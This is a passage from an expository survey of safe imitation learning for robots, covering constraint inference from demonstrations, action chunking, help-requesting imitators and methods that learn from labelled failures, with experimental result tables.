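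Zhang and colleagues tested this by imitating trained policies on simulated bodies. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, adding enough noise to the expert's actions improved performance about as much as DAgger and DART did. Performance collapsed at the highest noise level when the imitator trained on the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones. More noise helped up to a point, contrary to the usual advice to keep it very small.

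The theorem requires smooth dynamics, a smooth expert policy and an expert who reliably recovers from disturbances. It also requires someone to deliberately disturb a working system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots, and random steering inputs could be dangerous on a mountain road. Some driving researchers instead add the disturbances to the recordings afterwards, on a computer.

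### Carrying out several actions at once

In action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the state again. Control usually gets worse when a policy acts without observing the state, but in systems A and B above, the error grew because the learner kept responding to it in the wrong way. If the system settles down when left alone, observing it less often gives it time to do so.

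Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. The squared error during a run is then at most a constant multiple of the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the run is. The chunks don't have to be very long, and extra length brings little benefit. They assume that the learned policy would be stable in some model of the system, but that model need not be accurate.

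Their experiments support the explanation. They trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a difficult simulated task, hanging up a tool with a robot arm, and varied the chunk length, which is the number of predicted actions the arm carried out before the policy received a new observation. Slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Predicting long sequences but carrying out only the first action did not have the same effect. On HalfCheetah, which isn't stable by itself, chunking failed badly.

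Chunking suits robot arms because they often have a low-level controller that moves the arm to a requested position and holds it there, which makes the overall system stable. Chunking is risky when other things are moving. A car that commits to the next second of steering and braking can't react during that second to a child who steps into the road. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes systems in which nothing unexpected happens.

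### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) makes the strongest theoretical case for safe imitation. Its imitator starts with no knowledge of the demonstrator and learns while acting in an environment that never resets. When its prediction of the demonstrator's next action is uncertain, it can hand control to the demonstrator for that step.

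The imitator keeps a set of possible models of the demonstrator and updates how plausible each one is whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it finds the lowest probability that any of the most plausible models gives to each action, and takes that action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

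For example, suppose that under one model the driver brakes 70 per cent of the time and accelerates 30 per cent, while under another the split is 90 and 10 per cent. The imitator brakes 70 per cent of the time, accelerates 10 per cent, and asks for help the other 20 per cent.

If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action by itself. Its chance of reaching an unsafe state without ever asking for help is therefore no higher than the demonstrator's own risk. Requests for help can make some actions more likely, because the demonstrator may choose an action that the imitator would also have chosen. If the imitator asks with probability q, each action is at most 1 + q times as likely as under the demonstrator. If q is 0.1 per cent at every step, any event over 64 steps is at most 1.07 times as likely as under the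 demonstrator.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time, and that an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. Some methods need a list of unsafe states, but this one doesn't, so its guarantee also covers hazards that nobody has thought of.

It rests on several assumptions:

- The collection of models has to include the demonstrator's exact policy and give it some initial plausibility.
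- That model has to stay among the plausible ones. The user can make this more likely, but the imitator will then ask for help more often.
- The demonstrator always has to be available and able to take over in time.
- The demonstrator has to be safe to begin with. On Zhou and Li's grid, an unsafe run is not an unlikely event, so the theorem offers little protection.

The calculation is also far too large for any realistic collection of models. A practical version would need an approximation, such as training several neural networks and having the agent ask for help when they disagree. The theorem would no longer apply to that version, and networks trained on the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake, especially in states that none of them has seen.

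### Recovery examples and negative examples

The data from DAgger and from noisy demonstrations show how to recover after something has gone wrong, unlike the negative examples that Zhou and Li used. If a car has drifted to within half a metre of a drop, a recovery example shows the driver steering gently back, while a negative example shows the car going over the edge.

Behaviour cloning can train directly on a recovery example, which pairs a state with the right action. A negative example is harder to use because it rules out one action without showing which of the others is right. A driver who learns only that steering right leads over the edge still doesn't know how far to steer left, and turning too sharply could make the car skid.

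Even with a recovery example, inverse reinforcement learning can't determine how large the penalty for going over the edge should be, because the driver would make the same correction if there were a field beyond the edge instead of a drop. A recording of the fall, marked as a failure, would give the learner a reason to assign a large penalty.

Recovery examples can also teach the mistake they are meant to correct if the recording includes it. If an expert deliberately drifts towards the edge to show how to steer back, a clone trained on the whole run may learn to drift too. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this because the program causes the drift and the recording contains only the expert's intended actions.

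Some states have no recovery examples because nobody could recover from them. Once a car has driven off a cliff, no steering will help. A learner can only learn about such a state from a negative example, a rule or a model of the road, and it has to use that information while the car can still turn away.

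## What safe demonstrations can reveal about forbidden states

A careful driver's route can reveal where the danger is, even if the driver never goes near it. If someone who wants to get home quickly always takes a ten-kilometre road around a valley instead of a five-kilometre track across it, something is probably wrong with the track. This is the main argument that safe demonstrations can teach a learner about hazards. The routes an expert rejects are negative examples, provided the learner can work out which ones they are.

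Constraint inference, also called inverse constraint learning, uses the behaviour of an expert who avoids forbidden states to identify those states. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it usually starts with a known goal, such as making the shortest possible trip, and infers the limits the expert was respecting.

### Cheaper routes as negative examples

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this argument into an algorithm. The learner knows the cost that the expert was trying to minimise, how the system moves, which controls are possible, and where each task starts and ends. It doesn't know which region is unsafe. Any possible route that costs less than the expert's must pass through that region, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. The algorithm works as follows:

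1. Sample cheaper routes. The sampler starts with one such route, picks a random way to change it, changes it by a random amount that keeps it both possible and cheaper than the demonstration, and repeats.
2. Divide the space into cells, each with an unknown value of 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe).
3. Require every cell on a demonstration to be 0.
4. Require at least one cell on every cheaper route to be 1.
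5. Use an integer program, a solver for problems with whole-number unknowns, to find values that meet all the requirements.

Many different sets of unsafe cells usually fit the demonstrations. To find out whether a particular cell must be unsafe, the algorithm sets it to safe and runs the solver again. If no solution is left, the cell must be unsafe.

A route that scores better than the demonstration is a weak negative example, because it shows only that at least one cell along it is unsafe. If it crosses five unknown cells, it rules out just one of the 32 combinations of safe and unsafe cells, the one in which all five are safe. A route with a single unknown cell rules out half of all combinations, because that cell must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore change only a short stretch of a demonstration at a time.

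They illustrated the benefit on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, where the expert always took the shortest safe path. Each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, so there were 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. This is how many remained after each demonstration:

| Evidence used | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
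| Safe demonstrations and inferred unsafe routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

Since 256 is 2⁸, the four demonstrations must have covered 17 cells and left eight unknown. The shorter routes that the expert rejected proved that six of the eight were unsafe and that at least one of the other two was, which leaves three possibilities. More demonstrations would not help, because no choice of start and goal gives a shorter route that passes through only one of those two cells.

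The learner on the small grid learned a lot from only four runs, compared with the 10,000 that Zhou and Li's apprentice had. But the grid learner had an easier problem, because it knew the expert's costs and its moves had no random element.

### Why only the outer shell is certain

Chou and colleagues prove that the method can identify only a thin outer layer of the unsafe region with certainty. If the system moves at most a distance Δx in one step, every state identified this way lies within Δx of the region's edge.

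The learner can prove that a particular state is unsafe only if the state lies on a route that does better on the task than the expert's, and every other state on that route is known to be safe. The unsafe state must therefore be within one step of a safe one. If a robot moves up to 10 centimetres per step, it can prove only the outer 10 centimetres of a pond unsafe, however wide the pond is. If the robot moves continuously, it can prove only the pond's edge unsafe.

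A complete shell would keep the robot dry, since it can't reach the middle of the pond without first landing in the outer 10 centimetres. But the shell usually has gaps. When the expert minimises path length, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it gives no information about what lies beside it. For example, a driver who follows a straight road along the top of a cliff gives the learner no evidence of the cliff. The method therefore could not prove states unsafe along the long straight sides of an obstacle.

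Knowing what kind of constraint to look for helps a lot. In another experiment, a robot crossed hilly ground and had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner knew that the constraint was on steepness, and it recovered the exact limit from one safe route. That limit then applied to every hill on the map.

In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) extended this idea by assuming that the unsafe region has a certain shape, such as a set of boxes. The learner can then infer whether a state is safe even if no demonstration or more efficient route has passed through it. These inferences are reliable only if the assumed shape can describe the true region. A learner that allows for only two boxes when there are three may wrongly declare a state safe, and the data can't rule out another box that no demonstration came near.

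### Careless experts and lucky ones

A learner can infer forbidden states from an expert's detour only if it knows why the expert took it. If a driver takes a longer road for the view, a learner that assumes the driver wanted the fastest route could wrongly conclude that the shorter road is forbidden. Rewards are ambiguous in the same way, since different rewards can explain the same behavior. Chou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the expert's cost function is known. The learner also has to know how the machine moves, because a shortcut the expert didn't take may be physically impossible rather than unsafe.

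The expert also has to be competent, because the learner can conclude less from a demonstration that may be inefficient. If experts sometimes take routes up to 10 per cent longer than necessary, an 11-kilometre demonstration is evidence only that routes shorter than 10 kilometres are unsafe. When people steered a simulated car around obstacles, the 2018 method treated routes with less than 90 per cent of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90 and 100 per cent, it assigned a probability of being unsafe that fell as the cost rose. The resulting map had the largest error of any in the paper.

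A careless expert can also produce contradictions. If one demonstration wanders so much that a more efficient route exists entirely within cells that other demonstrations have shown to be safe, no map satisfies all the requirements. The 2019 version lets the solver drop the requirements for some of the inferred routes and satisfy as many of the rest as it can.

Chance can mislead a learner as a careless demonstrator can. On Zhou and Li's grid, a fifth of moves are random, so some runs are long only because random moves took the agent off course. A learner that treated each run as a deliberate choice would infer hazards that aren't there.

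These errors mostly make the learner too cautious. A lucky expert is more dangerous, because the algorithm marks every state on a successful run as safe. If an expert overtakes on a blind bend once without crashing, the algorithm treats overtaking there as allowed. If a more careful driver later takes a detour to avoid that bend, the algorithm has to explain the detour by marking some other part of the shorter road as forbidden.

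Even demonstrations from good experts are often consistent with infinitely many possible constraints. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that almost any movement by a robot arm in a cluttered home would break at least one of them. Their method assigns each possible constraint a probability, plans a movement that is safe with a chosen overall probability, and updates the probabilities using what the robot observes as it moves. This is more practical than requiring certainty, but the accuracy of the stated probability depends on the initial beliefs about which constraints are likely.

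### Replacing known dynamics with a learned model

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) removed the need to know in advance how the system moves. They trained a neural network on the safe demonstrations to predict the next state. They then randomly changed short stretches of the expert's actions and used the network to predict where the changed actions would lead. If a changed version appeared to earn more reward than the expert's own actions, counting the reward expected afterwards, they used it as a synthetic negative example. A second network learned the constraint from the demonstrations and these examples.

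Zhang's group used only the 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE, an earlier algorithm, also had 200,000 recorded steps from policies that might break the constraint. On five simulated robot tasks, the group's method still produced 35 to 97 per cent fewer unsafe steps than ICSDICE. In the best case, a four-legged robot averaged 2.8 unsafe steps out of 1,000, compared with 87.5 with ICSDICE.

In four two-dimensional mazes, a planner that used the inferred obstacles still spent 4 to 9 per cent of its steps in unsafe states. A planner with the true map spent 0 to 6 per cent of its steps in unsafe states, because its controller sometimes clipped corners.

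Zhang and colleagues prove that any alternative with a higher reward than the expert's behavior must break the constraint if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. They don't expect either condition to hold perfectly. The predictions are the greater concern because the network must extrapolate beyond the safe runs. Small changes keep the network close to familiar states, but they also limit how far from the expert's path it can find hazards.

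### Forbidding everything the expert did not do

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat every unfamiliar state as forbidden. Some methods are designed to do this. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes an earlier approach that draws a region around the states the expert visited, samples points around its boundary, and labels those points unsafe.

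On the five-by-five grid, forbidding every unvisited cell would have given exactly the right answer, but only because the four demonstrations had visited every safe cell. According to the 2018 paper, both doubtful cells were in fact unsafe. The same rule would forbid any safe state that the demonstrations missed. For example, a robot that had only watched someone make toast would conclude that the sink is off limits.

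Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain why methods tend to forbid every state the expert didn't visit, even when nobody intends this mistake. They describe constraint inference as a game between two players. One looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the current constraint. The other looks for the constraint that the first player's policies break most and the expert breaks least. If the policies include some random exploration, they eventually visit every state, and the easiest way to tell them apart from the expert is to forbid the states that only they visit. This does no harm on the original task, since the expert's route stays open, but it may block the only route to a new goal.

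One remedy is to use demonstrations of many tasks that share safety rules and look for one constraint that fits them all. Someone washing up will use the sink, which shows that it isn't forbidden. Nobody will break a plate during any of the tasks, so the constraint still forbids breaking plates.

One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. A constraint learned from just one of ten tasks with different goals included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and taking their average or maximum didn't work either. When one network learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real walls, and the robot matched the experts' performance and safety without practising in the real maze.

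In single-task tests, Kim's group found that their method learned far more accurate constraints than a version of the 2018 algorithm. They had to replace the older algorithm's sampler, though, because uniform sampling isn't feasible for runs of more than 1,000 steps with 30 numbers describing each state. The comparison therefore shows that the older method is hard to scale up, but it is weaker evidence of how well that method works on small problems.

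Recovering the true constraint exactly would take an enormous variety of tasks. Kim and colleagues show that it is possible with one suitable expert policy for every combination of state and action, if each expert is optimal and reaches the constraint's limit. Zhou and Li's grid has 64 cells and five actions, so this approach would need 320 different experts.

Some researchers argue that the agent doesn't need to recover the constraint exactly. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, a constraint learned from enough tasks will keep the agent about as safe as the experts on average, even if it is wrong about states that no task leads to. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. The guarantee doesn't require optimal experts, and in tests with noisy experts the learned policy got more reward than they did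 and was just as safe. But because the guarantee compares the agent with the experts, it permits whatever risk the experts took. It also covers only the average over familiar kinds of task, so the agent could still enter a dangerous state on an unusual one.

Lindner and colleagues' method favours caution in this trade-off, allowing only mixtures of behaviour that the demonstrators have already shown. It stayed safe on the team's random grids and does not require knowing the demonstrators' rewards, but Kim's group object that an agent restricted in this way may do very badly on a new task.

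### States from which failure is inevitable

A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. It is in what engineers call a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference recovers this tube instead of the failures themselves.

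A safe expert never enters the tube, the set of states that lead inevitably to failure. An expert told to avoid hitting a wall will therefore behave the same way as one told to avoid every state that leads inevitably to the wall, so their demonstrations can't distinguish the two rules. Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, with an expert who visits every state outside the tube and a perfect classifier, the inferred constraint is exactly the tube.

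One experiment used about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, with different starts and goals, to infer which states were forbidden. For an agile car, the inferred region nearly matched the obstacle. For a car that turned and changed speed less well, the region was noticeably larger. Both regions resembled the backward reachable tubes that a standard solver had calculated, which are the sets of states from which the car can't avoid a collision. Earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which may be why people assumed that these methods find the obstacle.

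The tube is more useful than the obstacle to the machine that gave the demonstrations, because it already accounts for braking distance. But it can be wrong for a different machine. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, and a lorry that brakes half as hard needs 50. A constraint inferred from the lorry would forbid the car from being 40 metres from a wall at that speed, although the car could stop with 15 metres to spare.

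In the other direction, the outcome depends on how the lorry uses the constraint. Qadri and colleagues assume a planner that looks ahead with the lorry's own dynamics, so it brakes early enough to stay out of the car's tube. They find these plans safe but sometimes more cautious than necessary. A safety check that used only the current state would be dangerous, because it would approve a lorry 30 metres from the wall on the grounds that a car could still stop from there.

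One proposal is to collect demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbid only the states that are forbidden for all of them. If one machine is agile enough, the remaining forbidden states should roughly match the true obstacle. The researchers who proposed this haven't tested it.

The 2018 algorithm is less exposed to this problem because it labels a state certainly unsafe only when it can rule out every other state on the route. A route through a doomed state always reaches a failure later, so the algorithm can't single out the doomed state. It can't single out the failure either, because no expert passes through the doomed state and shows it to be safe. For a machine that responds slowly, the algorithm may be able to prove very little.

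### Learning safe values without recovering the constraint

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, which learns how good each action is, counting both reward and safety, without first inferring the constraint. A classifier estimates how likely it is that a state came from the demonstrations. In familiar states, the agent gets the ordinary task reward. In unfamiliar ones, it gets a penalty that grows as the state looks less like the demonstrations. The algorithm also discourages the agent from valuing any action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in the most similar demonstrated state. An agent that strays therefore has a reason to return to familiar states, and it is less likely to pursue a large reward in an unfamiliar one.

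The SafeQIL experiments used four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations of each, none of which broke a safety rule. In this table, cost is the benchmark's measure of safety violations, and the unconstrained agent learned from reward alone.

| Task | Human: reward | SafeQIL: reward | SafeQIL: cost | Unconstrained: reward | Unconstrained: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 11.4 | 5.3 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 49.2 |
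| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 | 27.1 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 392.2 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 | −3.8 | 70.1 | 19.5 | 299.3 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 | −0.6 | 57.2 | 1.5 | 245.4 |

The demonstrations carried some information about danger, since SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30 to 93 per cent. But agents trained on demonstrations with zero safety cost still broke the rules on every task, and on the last two they also lost most of their usefulness. The agent also practised in the simulator during training, so it could enter unsafe states, though nobody told it which states were unsafe.

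Methods that do infer a constraint had mixed results on the same tasks. One of them, VICRL, was the safest on the circling task, with a cost of 5.5 and about the same reward as SafeQIL. But on the first task its cost was 63.0, worse than ignoring safety.

Nearly all of the methods generally got worse when Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations. They suspect that the human demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so the data paired similar states with conflicting actions. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the other evidence that varied demonstrations help only when the learner can tell what the variation means.

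### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning languages that looks like a formal version of the problem. A learner sees sentences from an unknown language one at a time and, after each one, guesses which language it is from a list of candidates. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* explains that every sentence of the language must appear at least once, and that the learner succeeds if its guess is eventually right, whatever order the sentences come in. Gold showed that no learner can always succeed if the list contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

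If a learner guesses a language that contains the true one plus some extra sentences, no sentence from the true language will contradict the guess. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that negative examples, sentences marked as not belonging to the language, remove this obstacle. The learner can keep guessing the infinite language until a negative example rules it out, and then only finite languages remain.

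Learning which states are safe from safe demonstrations is like learning a language from examples of its sentences. If the learner wrongly counts a cliff edge as safe, no number of safe runs will contradict it. If it wrongly counts the sink as forbidden, one demonstration of washing up will correct it. This is a good reason to prefer forbidding too many states over too few when the agent can tolerate the extra restrictions.

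However, the theorem doesn't prove that safe demonstrations can't reveal danger, because the two situations differ in several ways. One difference is that the theorem requires an infinite list of candidates. Gold also showed that a learner can always succeed with a finite list, as *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) notes, and even 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets form a finite list. On a grid, the learner can guess that only the visited cells are safe, and this guess becomes correct once every safe cell has appeared.

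But experts don't visit every safe cell. They have no reason to go to most of them, so in this respect real demonstrations are less informative than Gold's sentences.

In another respect, expert demonstrations are more informative than the example sentences in Gold's setting. A sentence that hasn't appeared yet may still come later, so its absence isn't evidence against it. But when an expert turns down a shorter route, that is evidence that the route is forbidden. The 2018 algorithm uses such evidence to narrow 256 possible sets to three without any recorded failures. It infers these negative examples by assuming that the expert is competent and has a known goal, so they are only as reliable as that assumption.

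An agent also may not need to identify the whole safe region. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner can eventually produce new, valid sentences of an unknown language from any countable list, using positive examples alone. Judging sentences from another source is harder. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, with positive examples alone, detecting invalid output is as hard as Gold's original problem, but that it is always possible when negative examples are added. By analogy, safe demonstrations might be enough for an agent to find some safe way of doing a task, but not for a safety monitor that has to judge any action another agent proposes. The analogy is loose, because these theorems allow any finite number of mistakes before the learner becomes reliable, and even a few mistakes are unacceptable in a car.

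## Experiments that add failures to the training data

In Gold's setting, one negative example can rule out a wrong guess that no number of positive examples could. Experiments with simulated and real robots show a more modest benefit. Training on recorded failures usually makes an imitator safer, but how much it helps depends on what the successful runs leave out and on whether the failures resemble those the agent would otherwise make.

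### Matching successes and departing from failures

Shiarlis and colleagues started from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that matches the expert's feature totals and is otherwise as random as possible. Their own algorithm also takes a set of failed runs. It gives every feature two reward weights, one from the successes and one from the failures, and adds them together. After each round of planning, it updates both:

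new success weight = old success weight − a(P − S)

failure weight = (P′ − F)/λ

S and F are the feature's average totals in the successful and failed runs. P and P′ are the current policy's totals when it starts where the successful and failed runs started, respectively. The numbers a and λ control how strongly each set of runs affects the reward.

Suppose a feature counts the steps a robot spends right beside a pedestrian. The successful runs average 0.5 such steps, the failed runs average 5, and the current policy averages 2 from either set of starting places. With a = 0.1, the success weight falls by 0.15. With λ = 10, the failure weight is −0.3. Both lower the reward for being near people. If the successful and failed runs are alike in some other feature, such as reaching the target, the failure weight for that feature stays close to zero once the policy resembles the successes, so the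 failures do little to discourage the robot from reaching the target.

The formula rewards any difference from the failures, even in the wrong direction. If the current policy spent 8 steps beside pedestrians, the failure weight would be positive and would encourage it to spend even more. Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large λ, so that the failures count for little at first, and reduce it gradually. They do this to keep the policy from oscillating, but it should also make this mistake less likely.

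The experiments tested the algorithm on a small grid in which a robot had to reach a target while an obstacle moved around. The "experts" and "failures" were both programs that followed hand-written rewards. When the expert's reward covered both reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle, a policy trained on successes and failures scored better on that reward from new starting positions than one trained on successes alone. However, it collided with the obstacle about as rarely.

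Adding failures to the training data did reduce collisions when the expert tried only to reach the target, ignoring the obstacle. The resulting policy collided even less than the expert did. This suggests that an agent that also learns from failures doesn't have to copy the risks the expert takes.

The reward map inferred from successes alone was flat around the obstacle, much like the one on Zhou and Li's grid, while the map inferred from both successes and failures had low rewards there. Adding failures still improved performance on the expert's reward when Shiarlis and colleagues raised the number of starting positions for successful runs from 5 to 2,000 and kept only 5 for failed runs.

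These failures were unusually informative, though, because they came from a program set up to collide. Accidental failures would probably contain fewer collisions and more irrelevant behaviour.

The same team also used data from a real telepresence robot. An expert drove it towards a person 47 times while avoiding another person. For safety, the researchers recorded the 59 failures in a simulator, where they deliberately drove the robot into people, followed them or stopped too close. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, and treated both as the true reward for testing. Adding failures again improved the score on the success reward but made little difference on the failure reward. They did not run the learned policy on the robot.

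### Subtracting the failures from a mixed dataset

Shiarlis and colleagues' algorithm needs a model of how the world responds to each action. Offline methods learn only from a fixed set of recordings, so the agent can't try anything until training is over. This avoids dangerous actions during training, but the agent also can't discover a failure that nobody recorded.

*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) addresses a situation that is common outside the laboratory. A few runs are labelled as unsafe, such as dashcam footage of accidents, and a much larger set of unlabelled recordings contains both safe and unsafe runs.

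Jang and colleagues point out that training the policy to be as different as possible from the failures is unstable, because the usual measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has no upper limit. Difference is also a poor goal by itself, because a policy can be very different from the failures and still be unsafe, as when a car drives into a field instead of tailgating.

SafeDICE instead subtracts the failures from the pile. If a share α of the pile comes from unsafe behaviour, then for every combination of state and action,

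frequency in the safe runs = (frequency in the pile − α × frequency in the failures)/(1 − α)

Suppose running a red light makes up 2 per cent of the steps in the pile and 5 per cent of those in the labelled failures. If α is 0.4, its frequency in the safe runs is (2 − 0.4 × 5)/0.6, which is zero. If braking at a junction makes up 8 per cent of the pile and 5 per cent of the failures, its frequency in the safe runs is 10 per cent.

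Nobody knows α in advance, so SafeDICE uses the largest value that doesn't make any frequency negative. In the example, any α above 0.4 would make the frequency of running red lights negative. This estimate is accurate if the unsafe runs contain at least one thing that safe runs almost never do. A classifier estimates the frequency ratios, and the policy then learns by behaviour cloning, with more weight on the steps that appear safe.

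The experiments used five simulated tasks. In cart-pole, the cart had to stay within part of its track. The walker and the four-legged robot had limits on how fast their joints could move. In the other two tasks, a small robot had to reach goals or press buttons without entering hazardous areas. The unlabelled data contained 5,000 runs for cart-pole and 2,000 for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Labelled failures | Runs over the safety limit: cloning | Runs over the safety limit: SafeDICE | Task score: cloning | Task score: SafeDICE |
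|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 80 | 48% | 34% | 100 | 100 |
| Walker | 10 | 22% | 0% | 98 | 100 |
| Four-legged robot | 50 | 38% | 24% | 100 | 100 |
| Reach goals | 50 | 38% | 21% | 94 | 92 |
| Press buttons | 50 | 49% | 30% | 89 | 71 |

SafeDICE was safer on every task, and its performance dropped sharply only on the button task. But it was still much less safe than the unlabeled safe runs in its training data. Its average safety cost was about three times theirs on the goal task and six times theirs on the button task.

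Plain cloning copied the whole dataset, including the unsafe runs, so it was bound to be unsafe. The table therefore shows that a few labelled failures help a learner pick out the safe runs from a mixture, but not how much adding failures would help if the dataset were safe to begin with.

### From a label on a run to a cost for each step

A label on a whole run doesn't show which step was dangerous. Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier using labels that apply only to groups of items, called bags. In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive, and negative otherwise.

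Suppose a driver brakes at a junction, follows a lorry too closely and turns left, and somebody marks the trip as unsafe. Any one of these steps, or any combination, could be to blame, so there are seven possibilities. If another trip marked as safe contains the same braking and left turn, only following the lorry too closely can explain the unsafe label. Chou and colleagues used the same logic to find unsafe cells on a route that an expert had rejected.

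The algorithm SafeMIL by Burnwal and colleagues has to manage without any runs marked as safe. It compares bags of labelled failures with bags from an unlabelled pile. Its bags don't contain the steps of a single run, as in the example above, but many runs or short pieces of runs. The method works as follows:

1. A neural network gives each combination of state and action a cost between 0 and 1.
2. The algorithm adds up the costs in each run or piece, counting later steps slightly less, and averages the totals over the bag.
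3. Training adjusts the network so that bags of failures get a higher average than unlabelled bags.

Braking and turning left occur about equally often in both types of bag, so raising their costs would not widen the gap. Following too closely is more common among the failures, so its cost goes up.

Large bags help because the unlabelled runs include failures, and a larger bag is more likely to contain at least one safe run. If 20 per cent of the unlabelled runs are safe, a bag of 8 contains a safe one 83 per cent of the time, and a bag of 128, the size used in the main experiments, almost always does. Larger bags made the policy safer in a swimming task, up to a point, but bag size made little difference in a goal-reaching task.

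The policy then clones the unlabelled runs, with less weight on those with higher estimated costs. With the settings used in the experiments, a run whose estimated total cost is one point higher than another's gets about 14 per cent as much weight.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL with 50 labelled failures and 200 unlabelled runs per task. In the table, a reward of 1 or a safety cost of 0 matches a reference policy that had access to the true rewards and costs. A negative cost means the agent was safer than the reference.

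| Task | Cost: cloning | Cost: SafeDICE | Cost: SafeMIL | Reward: cloning | Reward: SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 10.2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Circle within boundaries | 83.4 | 65.4 | 39.2 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Reach goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
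| Press buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −10.3 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

SafeMIL did best on tasks where the only unsafe behavior was moving too fast. It did less well on the navigation tasks. On the circling task, a simpler method that learned to prefer unlabelled runs over failures had a cost of only 4.8, and on the button task SafeMIL was no safer than plain cloning.

SafeDICE performed clearly worse here than in its own paper, and on several tasks it was no better than behavioral cloning. This may be because the dataset held 200 runs instead of thousands.

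Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, also found that SafeDICE's results were close to cloning's on most tasks, but they suggest a different reason. SafeDICE assumes that each run in the pile is either safe or very unsafe, whereas real recordings also include runs in between. This can't be the full explanation, because the pile in the SafeMIL experiments contained only low-cost and high-cost runs.

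OSIL learns step costs in a similar way, by comparing failed and unlabelled runs, but it also trains the network to represent neighbouring steps of a run similarly. It then estimates the cost of each action, including the cost of what is likely to follow, and trains the policy to copy the recorded actions while keeping that cost low. OSIL can therefore push the policy away from a particular action within a dangerous run, whereas SafeMIL can only give the whole run less weight.

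Averaged over six tasks, OSIL's safety cost was almost three times lower than that of the best alternative, with little loss of reward. Burnwal and colleagues also gave the algorithm the true step costs to see how much it lost by inferring them. The results were nearly identical on the three speed-limit tasks, but the true costs made the policy safer on the circling task. On the other two tasks, the inferred costs produced low-cost policies that earned less reward.

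### Learning mainly from bad demonstrations

Some methods learn mainly from failures. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) looks for a reward that is low for the bad runs and high elsewhere, together with a policy that does well under it. The paper shows that this amounts to maximising a statistical distance between the learned policy and the bad one, combined with a term for the learned policy's entropy (how random its actions are). *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) presents this kind of avoidance learning for cases without expert data.

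Both versions learn from unlabelled recordings as well as bad runs. In the UNIQ experiments, the unlabelled recordings included safe runs. The policy clones actions from these recordings, so it still has examples of competent behaviour to copy.

In one set of tests, the unlabelled data contained 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs. A small robot or a simulated car had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

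| Task | Cost: cloning | Cost: SafeDICE | Cost: UNIQ | Reward: cloning | Reward: UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, reach goals | 48.8 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 23.4 |
| Car, reach goals | 52.0 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| Robot, press buttons | 118.7 | 114.6 | 19.1 | 29.2 | 10.3 |
| Car, press buttons | 191.4 | 198.1 | 65.8 | 21.0 | 5.1 |

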